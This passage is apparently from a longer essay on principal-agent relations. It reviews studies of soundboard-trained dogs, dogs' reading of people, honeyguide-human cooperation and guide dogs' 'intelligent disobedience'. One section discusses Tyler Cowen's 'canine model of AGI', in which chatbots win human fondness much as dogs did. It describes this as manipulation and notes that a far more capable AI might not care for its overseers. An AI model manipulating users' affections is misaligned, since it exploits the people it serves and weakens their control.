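Bastos, Evenson and colleagues (2024), in *How do soundboard-trained dogs respond to human button presses?*, tested whether dogs understand the words when a person presses the buttons. They visited 30 dogs at home, covered the buttons for food, play and going outside with coloured stickers, and added a fourth button that played a nonsense word, "daxing". The experimenter wore headphones that gave only the colour to press and blocked out the recording, and the owner sat in the room in a sleep mask and headphones, so neither could give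 the dog a hint. Owners repeated the test on another 29 dogs, sometimes saying the word aloud instead of pressing the button.

The dogs responded appropriately to the words for play and for going outside, whether the word came from their owner or a stranger, spoken or recorded. For instance, they were more likely to start playing after "play" than after words unrelated to play. Bastos and colleagues do not report the same success for food words. The dogs had clearly learned what usually follows some of the words. However, they were listening in this test, as any dog does when its owner tells it to sit, and a dog that understands a word does not necessarily use it to ask for something.

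*Soundboard-trained dogs produce non-accidental, non-random and non-imitative two-button combinations* (Bastos, Houghton and colleagues, 2024), from the same research group, analysed 194,901 occasions on which 152 dogs used their soundboards over 21 months. Owners had recorded these on an app. The dogs pressed more than one button on 29% of the occasions. They mostly pressed buttons related to their daily needs. Their owners' presses predicted very little of what the dogs pressed, so the dogs were not just copying.

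The combinations of buttons the dogs pressed give some evidence that the presses were not accidental. Every household had arranged its buttons differently, so dogs that merely trod on neighbouring buttons should not have produced the same pairs across households. Yet some pairs, such as food with play, were more common than the popularity of each button would predict, and others, such as "later" with "love you", were rarer. The researchers ignored the order of the presses, so these results cannot show anything like grammar.

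The records have weaknesses. Owners may have opened the app more often when a press seemed interesting. The analysis also included only dogs with at least 200 recorded uses, so it left out any dog that never took to the buttons. Bastos and colleagues accept that the data do not show whether the dogs know what the words mean, or whether every dog could learn to use a soundboard. Some of the researchers in the two studies worked for companies that make such devices.

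In *Let's talk about "talking" dogs!*, a review of whether dogs could ever speak, Lenkei, Pérez Fraga and colleagues (2025) accept that button presses may be deliberate attempts to communicate, but they are doubtful about treating the presses as speech. They cite a concern that recording distorts words so much that dogs may not recognise them, although the dogs in the listening test responded to recordings and live speech alike. They also worry that owners who listen for words may pay less attention to the dog's natural signals, and may come to treat the dog as a toddler learning to talk, which could harm its welfare.

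Lenkei and colleagues recall Don, a German dog reputed to talk. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst studied recordings of him and concluded that he made ordinary dog noises that listeners mistook for words. Similarly, when Bunny presses "dog" and then "why" on her soundboard, viewers can easily read a question into it. People can still misread a dog that uses a soundboard, because they have to decide what the dog meant by each button.

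A dog may press "outside" because it wants to go out, or out of habit because pressing has often been rewarded. Psychologists distinguish between these in other animals by changing how much the animal wants the result. Researchers could do the same with a soundboard by counting a dog's presses of each button after a large meal on some days and after a long walk on others. A dog that is making requests should press "food" less after the meal and "outside" less after the walk, while a dog acting only from habit should choose much the same buttons on both kinds of day.

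A direct test of whether a dog's wishes affect what a person does would require the person to do exactly what the button says, without knowing whether the dog had eaten or been out. Otherwise the person's guesses about what the dog wants could explain the results. Sometimes the person would instead bring the wrong thing, to see whether the dog goes back to the button it had pressed. Swapping the buttons would show whether the dog goes by the word or the button's position. Neither of the 2024 studies ran such a test.

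Even a dog that passed could ask only with the words its owner chose for the board. Bastos, Evenson and colleagues expected dogs to learn words for routine events more easily than words such as "tomorrow". An owner can teach "outside" by opening the door, but has no similar way to show a dog what "tomorrow" means.

### What dogs understand about people

Dogs, in turn, notice some differences in what people are trying to do. Schünemann and colleagues (2021) had a person pass food to dogs through a gap in a transparent screen, and then fail to deliver a piece. The person either held it back on purpose, dropped it, or found the gap blocked. The dogs could walk round the screen and take the food, but they waited longer to do so when the person had held it back on purpose. This suggests that dogs can tell a refusal from a failed attempt, although the person also moved differently in the three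 cases, and the dogs may have reacted to the movements.

Dogs have also distinguished deliberate pointing from a similar arm movement in the same direction that was not meant for them, according to research cited in *Do Dogs Provide Information Helpfully?* (Piotti and Kaminski, 2016).

Dogs also respond to how their owners feel. In *Dogs distinguish authentic human emotions without being empathic*, Bräuer, Eichentopf and colleagues (2024) showed the owners of 77 dogs a happy, sad or neutral film clip about a dog and told them to ignore their own dog while they watched. Dogs stayed near their owners for longer during the sad clip than while the owners read instructions beforehand. But the clip always came second, and all three groups of dogs sat or lay down more by then, so some changes may reflect time spent in the room. The researchers had reasoned that an empathic dog would comfort a sad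 owner, and they concluded that the dogs could tell the emotions apart without empathy.

It is less clear how dogs interpret pointing. When one person points at a box for another, the gesture usually means that something is in it. A dog may take it as a command to go there. *Communication in Dogs*, a 2018 review, gives two reasons to think so. Dogs follow their owners' signals more readily than a stranger's, and they will follow a gesture towards food even when they can smell that the food is somewhere else.

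Völter, Gerwisch and colleagues (2025), in *Using mobile eye tracking to study dogs' understanding of human referential communication*, describe further evidence on both sides. In one experiment, a person pointed at one of two toys and the researchers then swapped the toys. The dogs preferred the place the person had pointed to over the toy that had been there, as they would if the person had sent them to that place. In another experiment, a person pointed at an empty spot, and the dogs kept exploring it, as if they expected to find something.

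In one experiment, 20 pet dogs wore goggles with a camera that tracked their eyes while an experimenter indicated which of two bowls held food. The dogs chose the right bowl 72% of the time when she pointed and looked at it, 64% when she only pointed and 57% when she only looked. Only the two results with pointing were reliably better than chance. When she pretended to throw a ball towards the bowl, the dogs looked to that side but chose correctly 50% of the time, no better than chance. When she pointed, and especially when she also looked at the bowl, the dogs' eyes tended to move from her hand to the bowl.

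Völter and colleagues take this as a sign that dogs understand that pointing is about a particular thing. The result counts against the idea that pointing merely shifts a dog's attention left or right. But an order can also be about a particular thing, such as "go to that bowl", so the experiment does not show that dogs take pointing as information rather than as an order. The difference matters when the dog already has its own belief. A dog that took pointing as information could weigh it against what it had smelled, while a dog that took it as an order would go to the bowl anyway.

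People can also tell dogs things with words. Most pet dogs learn at least a few commands, and some exceptional dogs, such as Rico and Chaser, have learned the names of tens or hundreds of objects. Bastos, Houghton and colleagues put the upper end for such dogs in the thousands. These vocabularies are more impressive because dogs seem to find object names harder than words for actions. But they are mostly names for things a dog can see and fetch. A person can use them to ask for one toy out of hundreds, but has no obvious way to use them to tell the dog that somebody will be home late.

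### Whether dogs notice what a person needs

Dogs show people where to find things the dogs want, such as a ball. In 2011, Juliane Kaminski and colleagues tested whether dogs would also show people where to find something that only the person wanted. A dog watched somebody hide an object while another person was out of the room. That person then came back and asked the dog to find it. According to Piotti and Kaminski's summary, dogs reliably indicated the place only when they were interested in the object themselves. In a follow-up with two hidden objects, the dogs did not distinguish between one they had seen the person use and one the person had ignored.

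The dogs might have failed because they did not care what the person needed or because they did not understand it. Piotti and Kaminski tried to find out which. An experimenter sat writing in a notepad while a dog watched, and then left. A helper hid a dog toy in one box and either put the notepad or a stapler in the other box or left it empty. The experimenter came back holding a pen, searched around her chair and asked the dog, "Where is it?"

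The 24 dogs mostly showed her the toy. 50% of them looked back and forth between her and the other box when it held the notepad, 67% when it held the stapler and 46% when it was empty, differences small enough to be due to chance. The one sign that the box's contents mattered to the dogs was that those that had watched the writing more closely spent more time looking at the box with the notepad and less time looking at the box with the stapler.

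The toy might have been too distracting, so the researchers left it out of a second experiment, with 48 dogs. The helper hid the notepad from the experimenter for half of the dogs and the stapler for the other half. Nearly all the dogs looked back and forth between the experimenter and the box, and they did so about as often in both groups. This included every dog in the stapler group, although the experimenter had never used the stapler. The dogs looked at the box for longer when it held the notepad, but mainly when the experimenter talked to them in a high-pitched voice.

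Piotti and Kaminski think the dogs may have had some idea of which object mattered to the person. This is possible, but the looking back and forth, which is the core of showing, did not depend on what she needed. Only the length of the looks did, and the dogs may have looked longer because they had seen her handling the notepad. The stapler group's behaviour is easiest to explain if the dogs took her searching as a request to find whatever somebody had hidden. On this explanation, they would have been willing to help when there was no toy to distract them, without needing to know what she was looking for.

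In an experiment by Macpherson and Roberts (2006), dogs did not help even when their owners pretended to have a heart attack in front of them. Bräuer and colleagues suggest that the dogs probably noticed their owners were acting. Dogs watch their owners constantly and have an excellent sense of smell, and an owner who is pretending may not sound, move or smell like a person in danger. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about what dogs would do in a real emergency, but it does show that an owner falling to the floor is not enough to make a dog go for help.

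Van Bourg and colleagues later gave dogs a simpler task, in which the owner sat inside a large box, apparently trapped, and the dog could open it. Bräuer and colleagues report that dogs were more likely to open the box when the owner called for help than when the owner calmly read aloud. This partly answers the earlier result, because it shows that an owner's distress can affect what a dog does. But only a third of the dogs opened the box. Some of the others may have wanted to reach their owners without knowing how the box worked. Those that opened it may have wanted to help, or may have been upset by the cries and wanted to be with their owners.

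This handicaps a dog less as a principal than it would as an agent. A dog that wants the garden door open only has to know what it wants. To act for a person, it would have to know what the person needs, and there is little evidence that an ordinary pet works this out without training.

### The vaccination

A dog can also fail to understand its own interests. When it goes to the vet for a yearly vaccination, it experiences a car ride, a room that smells of other animals, a table, a needle and perhaps a biscuit, but it does not understand why it is there. To want the vaccination, the dog would have to think of an illness it does not have, connect the injection with avoiding that illness, and prefer a small pain now to a greater harm that may never come. None of the research on showing, buttons or pointing suggests that a dog can do this.

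A better way to communicate would not solve the problem. An owner could add a "vaccination" button to the soundboard and drive to the vet whenever anyone pressed it. The dog might learn the word very well, but to the dog it would mean the car, the table and the needle. The dog would have no reason to press the button unless it liked the biscuit it got at the vet enough to put up with the visit, and in that case it would be asking for the biscuit.

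The dog could not judge the result either. Suppose one vet injects the vaccine, a second injects salt water by mistake, and a third gives the dog only a biscuit. The dog cannot tell the first two vets apart, and it has good reason to prefer the third. If dogs could choose their vets, a vet could attract more of them by skipping the injections. A principal that rewards agents for the parts of their work it can see may favour the agent that does the least for it.

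An owner knows more about vaccines than the dog does but can still misread the dog. A dog may shake on the vet's table because it is afraid or because it is in pain, though the setting makes fear the obvious explanation. Knowing why the injection is worth having doesn't help the owner tell fear from pain. In Wan's experiment, people who had owned a dog missed fear in four cases out of ten.

A dog can ask for some kinds of medical care and check whether they worked. If it has a thorn in its paw, it can hold the paw up and can tell when the pain has stopped, even though it knows nothing about tweezers. A principal can specify and check only outcomes it can represent, meaning those it can have in mind beforehand and recognise afterwards, but it does not have to understand how the agent achieves them.

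People often depend on work they cannot judge. Most patients, for example, could not tell a vaccine from salt water by looking at the syringe. But they can understand that the difference matters, so they can ask for evidence from trials, get a second opinion or support a regulator that inspects the factory. A dog can do none of these things because it does not know that there is anything to check.

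## Why people comply with dogs and with wild honeyguides

A stronger party might serve a weaker one out of fondness or because it gets something in return. Pet dogs are the best-known case of fondness. Many owners pay for their dog's vaccination even though the dog would not complain if they skipped it to save money, and they get up to open the garden door when they would rather stay on the sofa. The greater honeyguide is a case of mutual gain, since it leads people to bees' nests, where they get honey and the bird gets wax.

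### Cowen's argument from dogs

Tyler Cowen argues that people comply with dogs out of fondness in *The canine model of AGI* (2023), a Marginal Revolution blog post about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do more or less anything a person can. He says babies and dogs are already manipulating people with something like superintelligence. Dogs evolved alongside people and got people to be fond of them, and people now buy them toys, clothes and advanced surgery, and put up with scratched sofas. Dogs did not plan this. Friendly dogs had more puppies because people looked after them and their litters, while people tended to put down the nastier dogs or keep them away from children. Cowen accepts that people have also spayed a great many dogs, but thinks dogs still reproduced more by cooperating than they would have by attacking people.

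Cowen thinks chatbots could follow the same path. Users would recommend the ones they liked, and companies would make more of those. People and chatbots would grow fond of each other, and people would spend a little too much on the relationship. Some readers will object that AI could be far more intelligent than an Irish setter, and so more dangerous. Cowen replies that dogs are brilliant at getting people to love them, and that a really clever chatbot would learn from them.

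This comparison puts the AI in the dog's place. It explains how a party comes to please those who control its reproduction, and it holds only as long as people keep choosing which chatbots to copy. People who hoped to direct an AI far more capable than themselves would instead be in the dog's place. They would need the AI to be fond of them, and the history of dogs is no guarantee that it would be.

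Cowen calls the outcome a "Darwinian/Coasean equilibrium" and asks why so many people assume that AI and humans would have nothing to gain from trade. "Coasean" refers to the economist Ronald Coase, who argued that parties who can bargain easily will reach an arrangement that leaves all of them better off. Dogs fit the Darwinian half much better. A dog will sit for a biscuit, which is a sort of exchange, but it cannot bargain over whether to be a pet or what happens to its puppies. If one kind of dog does not suit people, they breed another kind.

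Reproductive success is also a poor measure of whether people listen to an animal. Chickens outnumber people several times over because people like to eat them. Dogs are much better off than chickens, but population size does not measure that.

### Faces that people like

Some direct evidence supports Cowen's claim that people favoured appealing dogs. In *Paedomorphic Facial Expressions Give Dogs a Selective Advantage* ("paedomorphic" means infant-like), Waller, Peirce and colleagues (2013) looked for behaviour that helps a shelter dog find a home. They filmed 29 dogs of bull breeds in four British shelters for two minutes each, while a stranger stood in front of the kennel with one hand out. They counted the days until someone adopted each dog, excluding two that had waited unusually long.

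Dogs that raised their inner eyebrows more often found a home sooner. The movement makes a dog's eyes look bigger and more like an infant's, and resembles a sad human expression. On the curve that Waller and colleagues fitted, a dog that raised its eyebrows five times in two minutes would wait about 50 days, compared with about 35 days for ten raises and about 28 days for fifteen. Dogs that wagged their tails more waited longer.

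Waller and colleagues tested twelve possible links with waiting time in a small sample. If none of the links were real and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 9% chance that at least one looked as strong as the eyebrow result. They acknowledge that the result is not statistically significant after the usual correction for multiple tests.

In *Evolution of facial muscle anatomy in dogs*, Kaminski, Waller and colleagues (2019) then looked for a physical difference between dogs and wolves. They dissected the faces of six dogs and four wolves, which were much alike except around the eyes. The dogs had a distinct muscle for raising the inner eyebrow, while the wolves had only a few fibres or a small tendon there. The researchers also filmed 27 shelter dogs and nine captive wolves facing a stranger. The typical dog raised its eyebrows ten times in two minutes and the typical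 wolf twice, and only dogs made the most intense movements. Kaminski and colleagues proposed that the muscle evolved because people preferred dogs with expressive eyebrows, perhaps without noticing.

Researchers have since challenged both parts of this explanation. Bremhorst, Mills and colleagues (2021), in *‘Puppy Dog Eyes’ Are Associated With Eye Movements, Not Communication*, trained 21 dogs, nearly all Labradors, to wait at a box for food or a toy. Either a person sitting inside the box, facing the dog, handed over the reward, or a machine delivered it. The dogs raised their eyebrows more with the machine, the opposite of what we would expect if they did it to influence people. They never moved their eyes without raising or tensing their eyebrows, and their eyebrows moved while their eyes stayed still in only 6% of cases. Bremhorst and colleagues suggest that the shelter dogs may simply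 have looked up at the stranger more than the wolves did.

The muscle is common in wild relatives of the dog. Cunningham, Shankar and colleagues (2024), in *Coyotes can do 'puppy dog eyes' too*, found it well developed in coyotes, and checked the genes of four of the animals to rule out dog ancestry as the explanation. de Souza-Junior, Souza and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Domestication*, found it in all twelve animals they dissected from four South American species, whose ancestors separated from those of wolves and dogs about nine to ten million years ago. Nobody domesticated these animals, so it is more likely that early members of the dog family had the muscle and wolves mostly lost it. Breeding may still have changed how it works, since de Souza-Junior and colleagues cite evidence that dogs' facial muscles contain more fast-acting fibres than wolves' do.

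People can be fond of a dog's face however its muscles arose. An experiment by Nagasawa and colleagues, described by Kaminski and colleagues, provides stronger evidence of attachment. When dogs and people looked into each other's eyes, both produced more oxytocin, a hormone also involved in bonding between mothers and infants. The researchers did not find this effect between wolves and people.

Even if adopters prefer dogs that raise their eyebrows often, the dogs are not directing them, because the movement affects what people do whether or not it is related to what the dog wants. A dog that raises its eyebrows because it is watching a stranger's hand gets a home just as fast as one that raises them because it wants to leave with the stranger.

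### What dogs do not decide

Dogs don't ask for much of the care on Cowen's list, such as clothes, and they would avoid surgery if they could. Cowen wonders how much of this spending dogs would trade for meat. If dogs could choose, they would probably spend the money very differently.

An owner can care for a dog without putting it in charge. This is easy to miss when the dog wants its dinner, because the owner also thinks it should eat, but it is clearer in larger decisions, where the dog's wishes and the owner's judgment can differ.

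Neutering is the clearest case. It can prevent unwanted litters and some diseases, and an owner may choose it out of concern for the dog. But the dog has no say in it and can no longer have puppies afterward. Cowen counts breeding as the reward that dogs received for being friendly, but a person decides whether any individual dog gets to breed.

People also decide what dogs look like. Many like flat faces with large eyes, so breeders have produced pugs and bulldogs that struggle to breathe. The liking for infant-like faces that may help a shelter dog find a home has therefore given other dogs lifelong poor health. It may also have made dogs' expressions harder to read. Hobkirk and Twiss (2024), in *Domestication constrains the ability of dogs to convey emotions via facial expressions*, could predict nine emotional states from the facial movements of captive wolves, but did much worse with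 rescue dogs. They attribute the difference to changes that selective breeding has made to dogs' faces. If they are right, people's preference for certain faces has weakened one of the signals dogs use to get things from people.

A dog's ordinary day also follows its owner's timetable. The dog can get the garden door opened by standing at it, but this doesn't work at the street door, and the dog stays home when its owner goes to work. Some of these limits protect the dog from traffic and others merely suit the owner, but the dog is confined either way.

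The most serious decision is whether the dog lives. Shelters in the United States alone still kill hundreds of thousands of dogs a year. Some are too ill or dangerous to rehome, but others are healthy dogs that nobody adopted. These dogs can beg, whine and look back and forth as well as the dogs that get surgery, but they have no particular person attached to them. People don't feel for dogs in general what they feel for their own dog, and even that protection can end when an owner moves house or runs out of money.

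Most of the world's dogs are probably not house pets. They roam streets, villages and farmland, some with an owner who feeds them and many without. They have more freedom than pets, since they choose where they go and often which dogs they mate with. But people in many places throw stones at them or poison them, and nobody pays for their surgery. The fondness that Cowen describes also depends on custom, and is less common where people regard dogs as impure.

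The argument from dogs therefore supports a narrower conclusion than "manipulation" suggests. Attachment can lead a much stronger party to devote a great deal to a weaker one and grant many of its small requests, but it has not given dogs control over their own breeding, movement or death, even in the homes where people love them most.

### An exchange of wax for honey

People and honeyguides work together to get food. Honeyguides eat beeswax, and they know where bees' nests are because they visit them regularly. But the nests are often in deep crevices high in trees, and bees can sting a honeyguide to death. People have fire and axes, but have trouble finding the nests.

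The University of Cambridge's *How honeyguide birds talk to people* (2016) describes how honeyguides and honey-hunters each make up for what the other lacks. A honeyguide approaches people with a chattering call, or a honey-hunter calls until a bird comes. The bird flies from tree to tree towards a nest, and the people follow. Near the nest it often changes its call, and then it falls silent and perches. The hunters look for the nest, raise a burning bundle of twigs and leaves to it to subdue the bees, and usually cut down the tree. They take the honey, and the bird eats the wax they leave behind. A Portuguese missionary described the same arrangement in 1588.

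The hunters and the honeyguide are each the principal for one part of this work, since the bird finds a bees' nest for the hunters and they open it for the bird. People are far more capable than a honeyguide in general, but the bird is better at finding nests, so it has something to offer them. Both sides can also check the result, since the hunters can see whether there is a nest and the bird can see whether there is wax.

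The bird does not always get what it wants. The Yao honey-hunters of northern Mozambique leave a nest alone if the tree is too hard to cut or the nest seems to hold too little honey. When they do harvest, they often set out pieces of wax for the bird on a bed of leaves. The Hadza of Tanzania instead bury or burn much of the wax, because they believe a hungry bird will guide them again, according to Science News' *Humans, birds communicate to collaborate*. The birds keep guiding the Hadza anyway. A honeyguide can do little about stinging bees by itself, so even a few scraps may be worth the trip, and people, as the stronger party, can keep most of the gain.

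The bird that leads people to a nest may not even get the wax. *Guides and cheats*, a 2023 study, describes other honeyguides that arrive after the people have left and eat wax from the nest.

### Calling the bird

Yao honey-hunters call honeyguides with a loud trill followed by a grunt ("brrr-hm"). Claire Spottiswoode, Keith Begg and Colleen Begg tested whether the call works in *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism* (2016). Spottiswoode walked with two Yao hunters on 72 fifteen-minute searches while a portable loudspeaker played a recording every seven seconds. It played the honey-hunting call on a third of the searches. It played Yao words on another third, such as "honeyguide" or the name of the person speaking, in case any human voice would attract the birds. It played dove calls on the rest, in case any animal sound would. The recordings were about equally loud.

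*Honeyguides and humans* (Why Evolution Is True, 2016) gives the success rate for each sound. With 24 searches per sound, the rates correspond to these counts.

| Sound | Searches | A honeyguide guided the hunters | The hunters found a nest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honey-hunting call | 24 | 16 | 13 |
| Yao words | 24 | 6 | 4 |
| Dove | 24 | 8 | 4 |

The call roughly doubled the chance that a bird would guide the hunters and tripled the chance of finding a nest. The hunters could hear which sound the speaker was playing and may have searched harder when it was the one they trusted, but searching harder would hardly bring more birds. Most of the benefit seems to come from getting a bird to join. Once one had joined, the hunters found a nest in 13 of 16 searches with the call and 8 of 14 with the other sounds, too few searches to show whether the call also helped after that point.

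The researchers also followed birds on ordinary hunts, and people found at least one nest on 73 of the 97 hunts led by a honeyguide. On 58 journeys, the direction in which the bird first set off differed from the direction of the nest by an average of only 1.7 degrees. Errors to the left and right partly cancel out in this average, so not every bird necessarily flew straight, but the birds clearly knew where they were going.

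Honey-hunters elsewhere use different calls. The Hadza of Tanzania whistle a melody like birdsong, which may keep them from scaring off the game they are also hunting. The Yao call, used in Mozambique, sounds clearly human and may warn away elephants and buffalo. Spottiswoode and the anthropologist Brian Wood played both calls in both countries for *Culturally-determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides* (2023). In Tanzania, honeyguides were over three times as likely to cooperate after the Hadza whistle as after the Yao call. In Mozambique, they were almost twice as likely to cooperate after the Yao call as after the whistle, according to the University of Cambridge's *Successful honey-hunters know how to communicate with wild birds*.

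Differences in how well the sounds carried did not explain this, so the birds have probably learned the calls that local people use. They can't have learned them from their parents, because honeyguides lay their eggs in other birds' nests and don't raise their own young. They may copy other honeyguides or find out for themselves which sounds lead to wax. Hunters do best to use the call that the local birds know, and the birds do best to answer it, so the convention lasts even though no sound is inherently better than another. Hunters and birds don't need to understand each other on any other subject for this to work.

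### When the bird leads people to a snake

Honey-hunters across Africa have long said that a honeyguide sometimes leads people to a dangerous animal. Some communities regard this as punishment for failing to leave the bird any wax. If they are right, the honeyguide can enforce its exchange of guidance for wax, even though it is the weaker party.

*To Bees or Not to Bees* (Lloyd-Jones, Muamedi and Spottiswoode, 2025) reports four cases, from 108 honey hunts in Mozambique in 2018, in which honeyguides led the researchers to an animal instead of a bees' nest. The animals were a puff adder, a black mamba, a python and a dead galago (a small nocturnal primate). The birds seem to have led them there deliberately. They fell silent on arrival, as they do at a nest, and in both cases with usable sound recordings they had first switched to the call they make when a nest is close. This never happened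 to the researchers on roughly 350 other hunts in earlier and later years.

To test the idea of punishment, the researchers looked at how often people had harvested nests nearby in the previous week, leaving wax behind. The average was 31% before the four hunts that ended at another animal and 57% before seven that ended at bees. The difference fits the idea of punishment, but with so few hunts it could easily be chance, and the researchers could not tell whether the same birds were involved. Individual cases are also mixed. The bird that led people to the python had just shown them a nest that they chose not to harvest, but another bird led them to the dead galago straight after a nest that they did harvest.

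Lloyd-Jones and colleagues have better reasons to doubt that honeyguides punish people. Punishment would benefit a bird only if it could recognise the person who had cheated it, meet that person again and get them to behave better. Hunters range over hundreds of square kilometres and deal with many birds, so repeat meetings are probably rare. Honeyguides also show no sign of punishing people more where hunters deliberately withhold wax. The researchers think it more likely that the bird remembers a place where it saw something notable and mistakes it for the site of a bees' nest.

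The belief in punishment could help the birds even if it is false, because hunters who hold it may treat them better than they otherwise would. For *Recreational honey-hunting with honeyguides in the Kingdom of Eswatini* (2025), Nhlabatsi, Dlamini and colleagues interviewed 80 honey-hunters in the southern African country. Of the 77 who had followed honeyguides, 30 said a bird had led them to another animal, and 27 of those thought it had done so on purpose. Hunters there leave wax, grubs or honey for the bird because they fear meeting dangerous animals if they don't. The Yao instead believe the bird is warning them, which also encourages them to reward it. All 21 Yao hunters whom Lloyd-Jones and colleagues asked gave this as one of their reasons for rewarding honeyguides.

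A large share of hunters could have such a story even if the birds rarely make mistakes. If about 4 in 460 hunts end this way, as in the Mozambican researchers' experience, a hunter has a 39% chance of at least one such hunt in fewer than sixty. Some of the stories will also describe chance encounters on the way to a nest.

In Eswatini, 25 hunters said a honeyguide had led them to a man-made beehive. The bird could not know that the honey had an owner, and the hive served it as well as any other nest.

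### When people stop wanting wild honey

The arrangement gives a honeyguide influence over people. It chooses a bees' nest, and they walk to it and often cut down a tree. But the bird has this influence only while people want wild honey and need help finding it. A person who buys sugar in a shop has no reason to follow the bird, which has nothing else to offer. The partnership has already vanished from many parts of Africa, according to the University of Cambridge.

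When people stop answering honeyguides, the birds lose a supplement to their diet but can survive, because they mostly eat insects. Most pet dogs would be in serious trouble if their owners stopped feeding them. The honeyguide's independence also means that people don't neuter it or breed it for its looks, and neither side can make the other take part.

Fondness survives some changes that would end a partnership based on gain. People once kept many more dogs to hunt, herd and guard. Most owners in cities now need none of these services, but they still keep dogs and go on feeding them when they are too old to be useful. If the stronger party might stop needing what the weaker one provides, attachment protects the weaker party better than mutual gain does. But it offers little protection if the attachment itself changes, and even while it lasts, the stronger party still makes the large decisions.

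A bargain is less vulnerable to a loss of affection because it does not depend on affection. It also commits the stronger party to something specific, since the birds would have little reason to keep guiding hunters who never left them any wax. But the bargain weakens as the stronger party becomes better able to do without help. If someone built a cheap device that located bees' nests, people could want honey as much as ever and still ignore the bird.

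Eswatini falls between the two. Only 15% of the hunters there said they relied significantly on selling honey, and that figure includes some who also kept bees. Most had learned as boys, often while herding cattle with friends, and many still hunt honey in their spare time. Many have seen the practice decline and attribute this to schooling, jobs and the loss of wild habitat. Nhlabatsi and colleagues still expect it to continue because people value it as part of their culture and social life.

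The researchers found their hunters through a radio advertisement, which would attract enthusiasts, so the interviews cannot show how many people have given up. The hunters still want the honey, to eat and as medicine, but they mostly no longer have an economic need for it. They follow the bird partly because they enjoy the hunt.

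## Guide dogs and handlers who cannot see the road

A honeyguide chooses which bees' nest to visit, and the people who follow it can see the nest when they get there. A guide dog's handler, who is the principal, chooses where to go but cannot see hazards on the way, such as a hole in the pavement or a car turning across the road.

### Who does what

To design a robot that could do a guide dog's job, Hwang, Xia and colleagues (2022) interviewed five handlers and three trainers for *System Configuration and Navigation of a Guide Dog Robot*. The handler has to keep a map of the route in mind, tell the dog to go forward, left or right, and decide when to cross a street. The dog steers round obstacles and stops at kerbs and stairs. It can also find something nearby, such as a door or a bus stop, if it has learned the word for it.

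The dog's harness has a stiff handle, which the handler holds while walking beside the dog's hindquarters. The handler immediately feels the dog slow, turn or stop, which is hard to tell from a soft leash, but the handle doesn't show why the dog did so. Most guide dogs walk on the left, which leaves the handler's right hand free to feel around when the dog stops. At a kerb, the handler is close enough to find the edge with one foot.

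*Seeing Eye Dogs*, from The Seeing Eye, a guide dog school in New Jersey, describes how a handler and dog cross a street. At the kerb, the handler listens until the traffic is moving parallel to the crossing, then says "forward". The dog watches for cars turning right on a red light, running the light or otherwise entering the crossing. If the road is clear, the dog sets off, and the handler feels the pull and follows. If a car is coming, the dog stays still. The handle doesn't move, so the handler stays too, listens again and repeats the command. When it is safe, the dog walks straight to the opposite kerb, where the handler gives the next direction.

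The handler checks the road by hearing and the dog by sight. The handler can hear traffic that the dog isn't looking at, and the dog can see a car whose engine the handler can't pick out. In most cases, both have to miss a car for it to hit them. But roadworks, for example, could impair both at once by drowning out the traffic and frightening the dog.

### The Seeing Eye in the 1930s

The Seeing Eye was the first guide dog school in the United States. Dorothy Harrison Eustis, a philanthropist and dog breeder, and Morris Frank, a blind salesman, founded it in January 1929. Trainers in Germany had already prepared dogs to guide soldiers blinded in the First World War. In 1928, Frank and a dog called Buddy crossed Manhattan's West Street, nicknamed "Death Street", in front of sceptical reporters, according to The Seeing Eye's *Our Mission* (2026).

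The Seeing Eye began with German shepherds, a breed that Americans knew mainly as police dogs. The German police dog trainer Konrad Most used fear to get unconditional obedience from them. An unconditionally obedient guide dog would be dangerous, because a handler who can't see a car will sometimes order the dog to walk in front of it. A dog that ignored orders might keep its handler safe but wouldn't get them to work. The school needed a dog that would generally obey but refuse orders that would put the pair in danger. It called this *intelligent disobedience*.

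*Cocreating guide dog partnerships* (Pemberton, 2019) describes the school's methods using 20 volumes of lectures by its head trainer, Jack Humphrey. Humphrey believed that nobody could force a dog to guide well. Instructors spent the first week playing with a new dog and feeding it so that it would trust them. They gave commands in a warm tone because Humphrey wanted the dog to treat "forward" as a request and grant it if it was safe to do so.

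Much of the method aimed to stop the dog from relying on the instructor's eyesight. A person who can see a kerb tends to slow slightly before it, and a dog can learn to stop when the person slows. Such a dog would stop correctly with its instructor but walk a blind handler off the kerb. To learn how blind people move, instructors wore a blindfold 24 hours a day for their first month. After that, they took it off but had to keep walking as if they were blind. If the dog failed to stop at a kerb, the instructor had to stumble over it, and if the dog passed too close to a pedestrian, the instructor had to bump into them. Turning a shoulder to avoid the bump would have taught the dog to respond to a change in the harness instead of to the pedestrian.

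Humphrey applied the same reasoning to setting off. After saying "forward", the instructor could point but had to keep both feet still until the dog pulled on the harness. A dog that waited for the person to step first was unsafe, because a blind person can't know when it is safe to step.

The problem came back when a blind student took over the dog. The dog knew its instructor better and might look to the instructor for cues instead of the student, so the instructor stopped touching or speaking to it, and the student gave all the commands. Graduates sent the school monthly reports. If a pair stopped working safely together, the school retrained whichever of them needed it, and retired the dog if that failed. Pemberton warns that the lectures give an idealised picture. The lectures are good evidence of what the school was trying to prevent, but not of how often its dogs led people into obstacles.

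### Training and selection today

The Seeing Eye uses similar methods today. Volunteer families raise the puppies for about a year, and an instructor then trains each dog for four months, mainly through repetition and praise, gradually adding distractions such as toys and food. According to The Seeing Eye's *Stage 3* (2024), dogs learn to ignore orders to cross against traffic or to step off the edge of a subway platform when no train is there. Whole Dog Journal's *Intelligent Disobedience* reports that trainers used to teach refusal with aversives, meaning things a dog dislikes.

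Instructors now wear a blindfold on test walks with each dog, to make sure that unconscious cues aren't helping it. They do this halfway through the four months of training and again, on a harder route, at the start of the last month. A training manager follows close behind on the first walk, and presumably on the second, and can see any mistakes. Trainers at CNIB, a Canadian charity for blind people, also swap dogs towards the end of training to check that each dog will work for somebody else.

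These tests still don't account for the difference in skill between instructors, who are expert dog handlers even in a blindfold, and the people who will depend on the dog. Craigon, Hobson-West and colleagues (2017), in *She's a dog at the end of the day*, point out that a professional can get good behaviour from a dog whose problems will show up with a less experienced owner. They recommend that schools assess whether an ordinary owner could handle the dog as well.

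The Seeing Eye, a guide dog school, breeds its own dogs and looks for those that enjoy cooperating with people, because in its experience "intelligence has little to do with trainability". Only about 60% of the dogs that return from their volunteer families for training succeed, including those the school keeps for breeding. The school breeds about 500 puppies a year and provides dogs to up to 230 people, so fewer than half of the puppies become guides.

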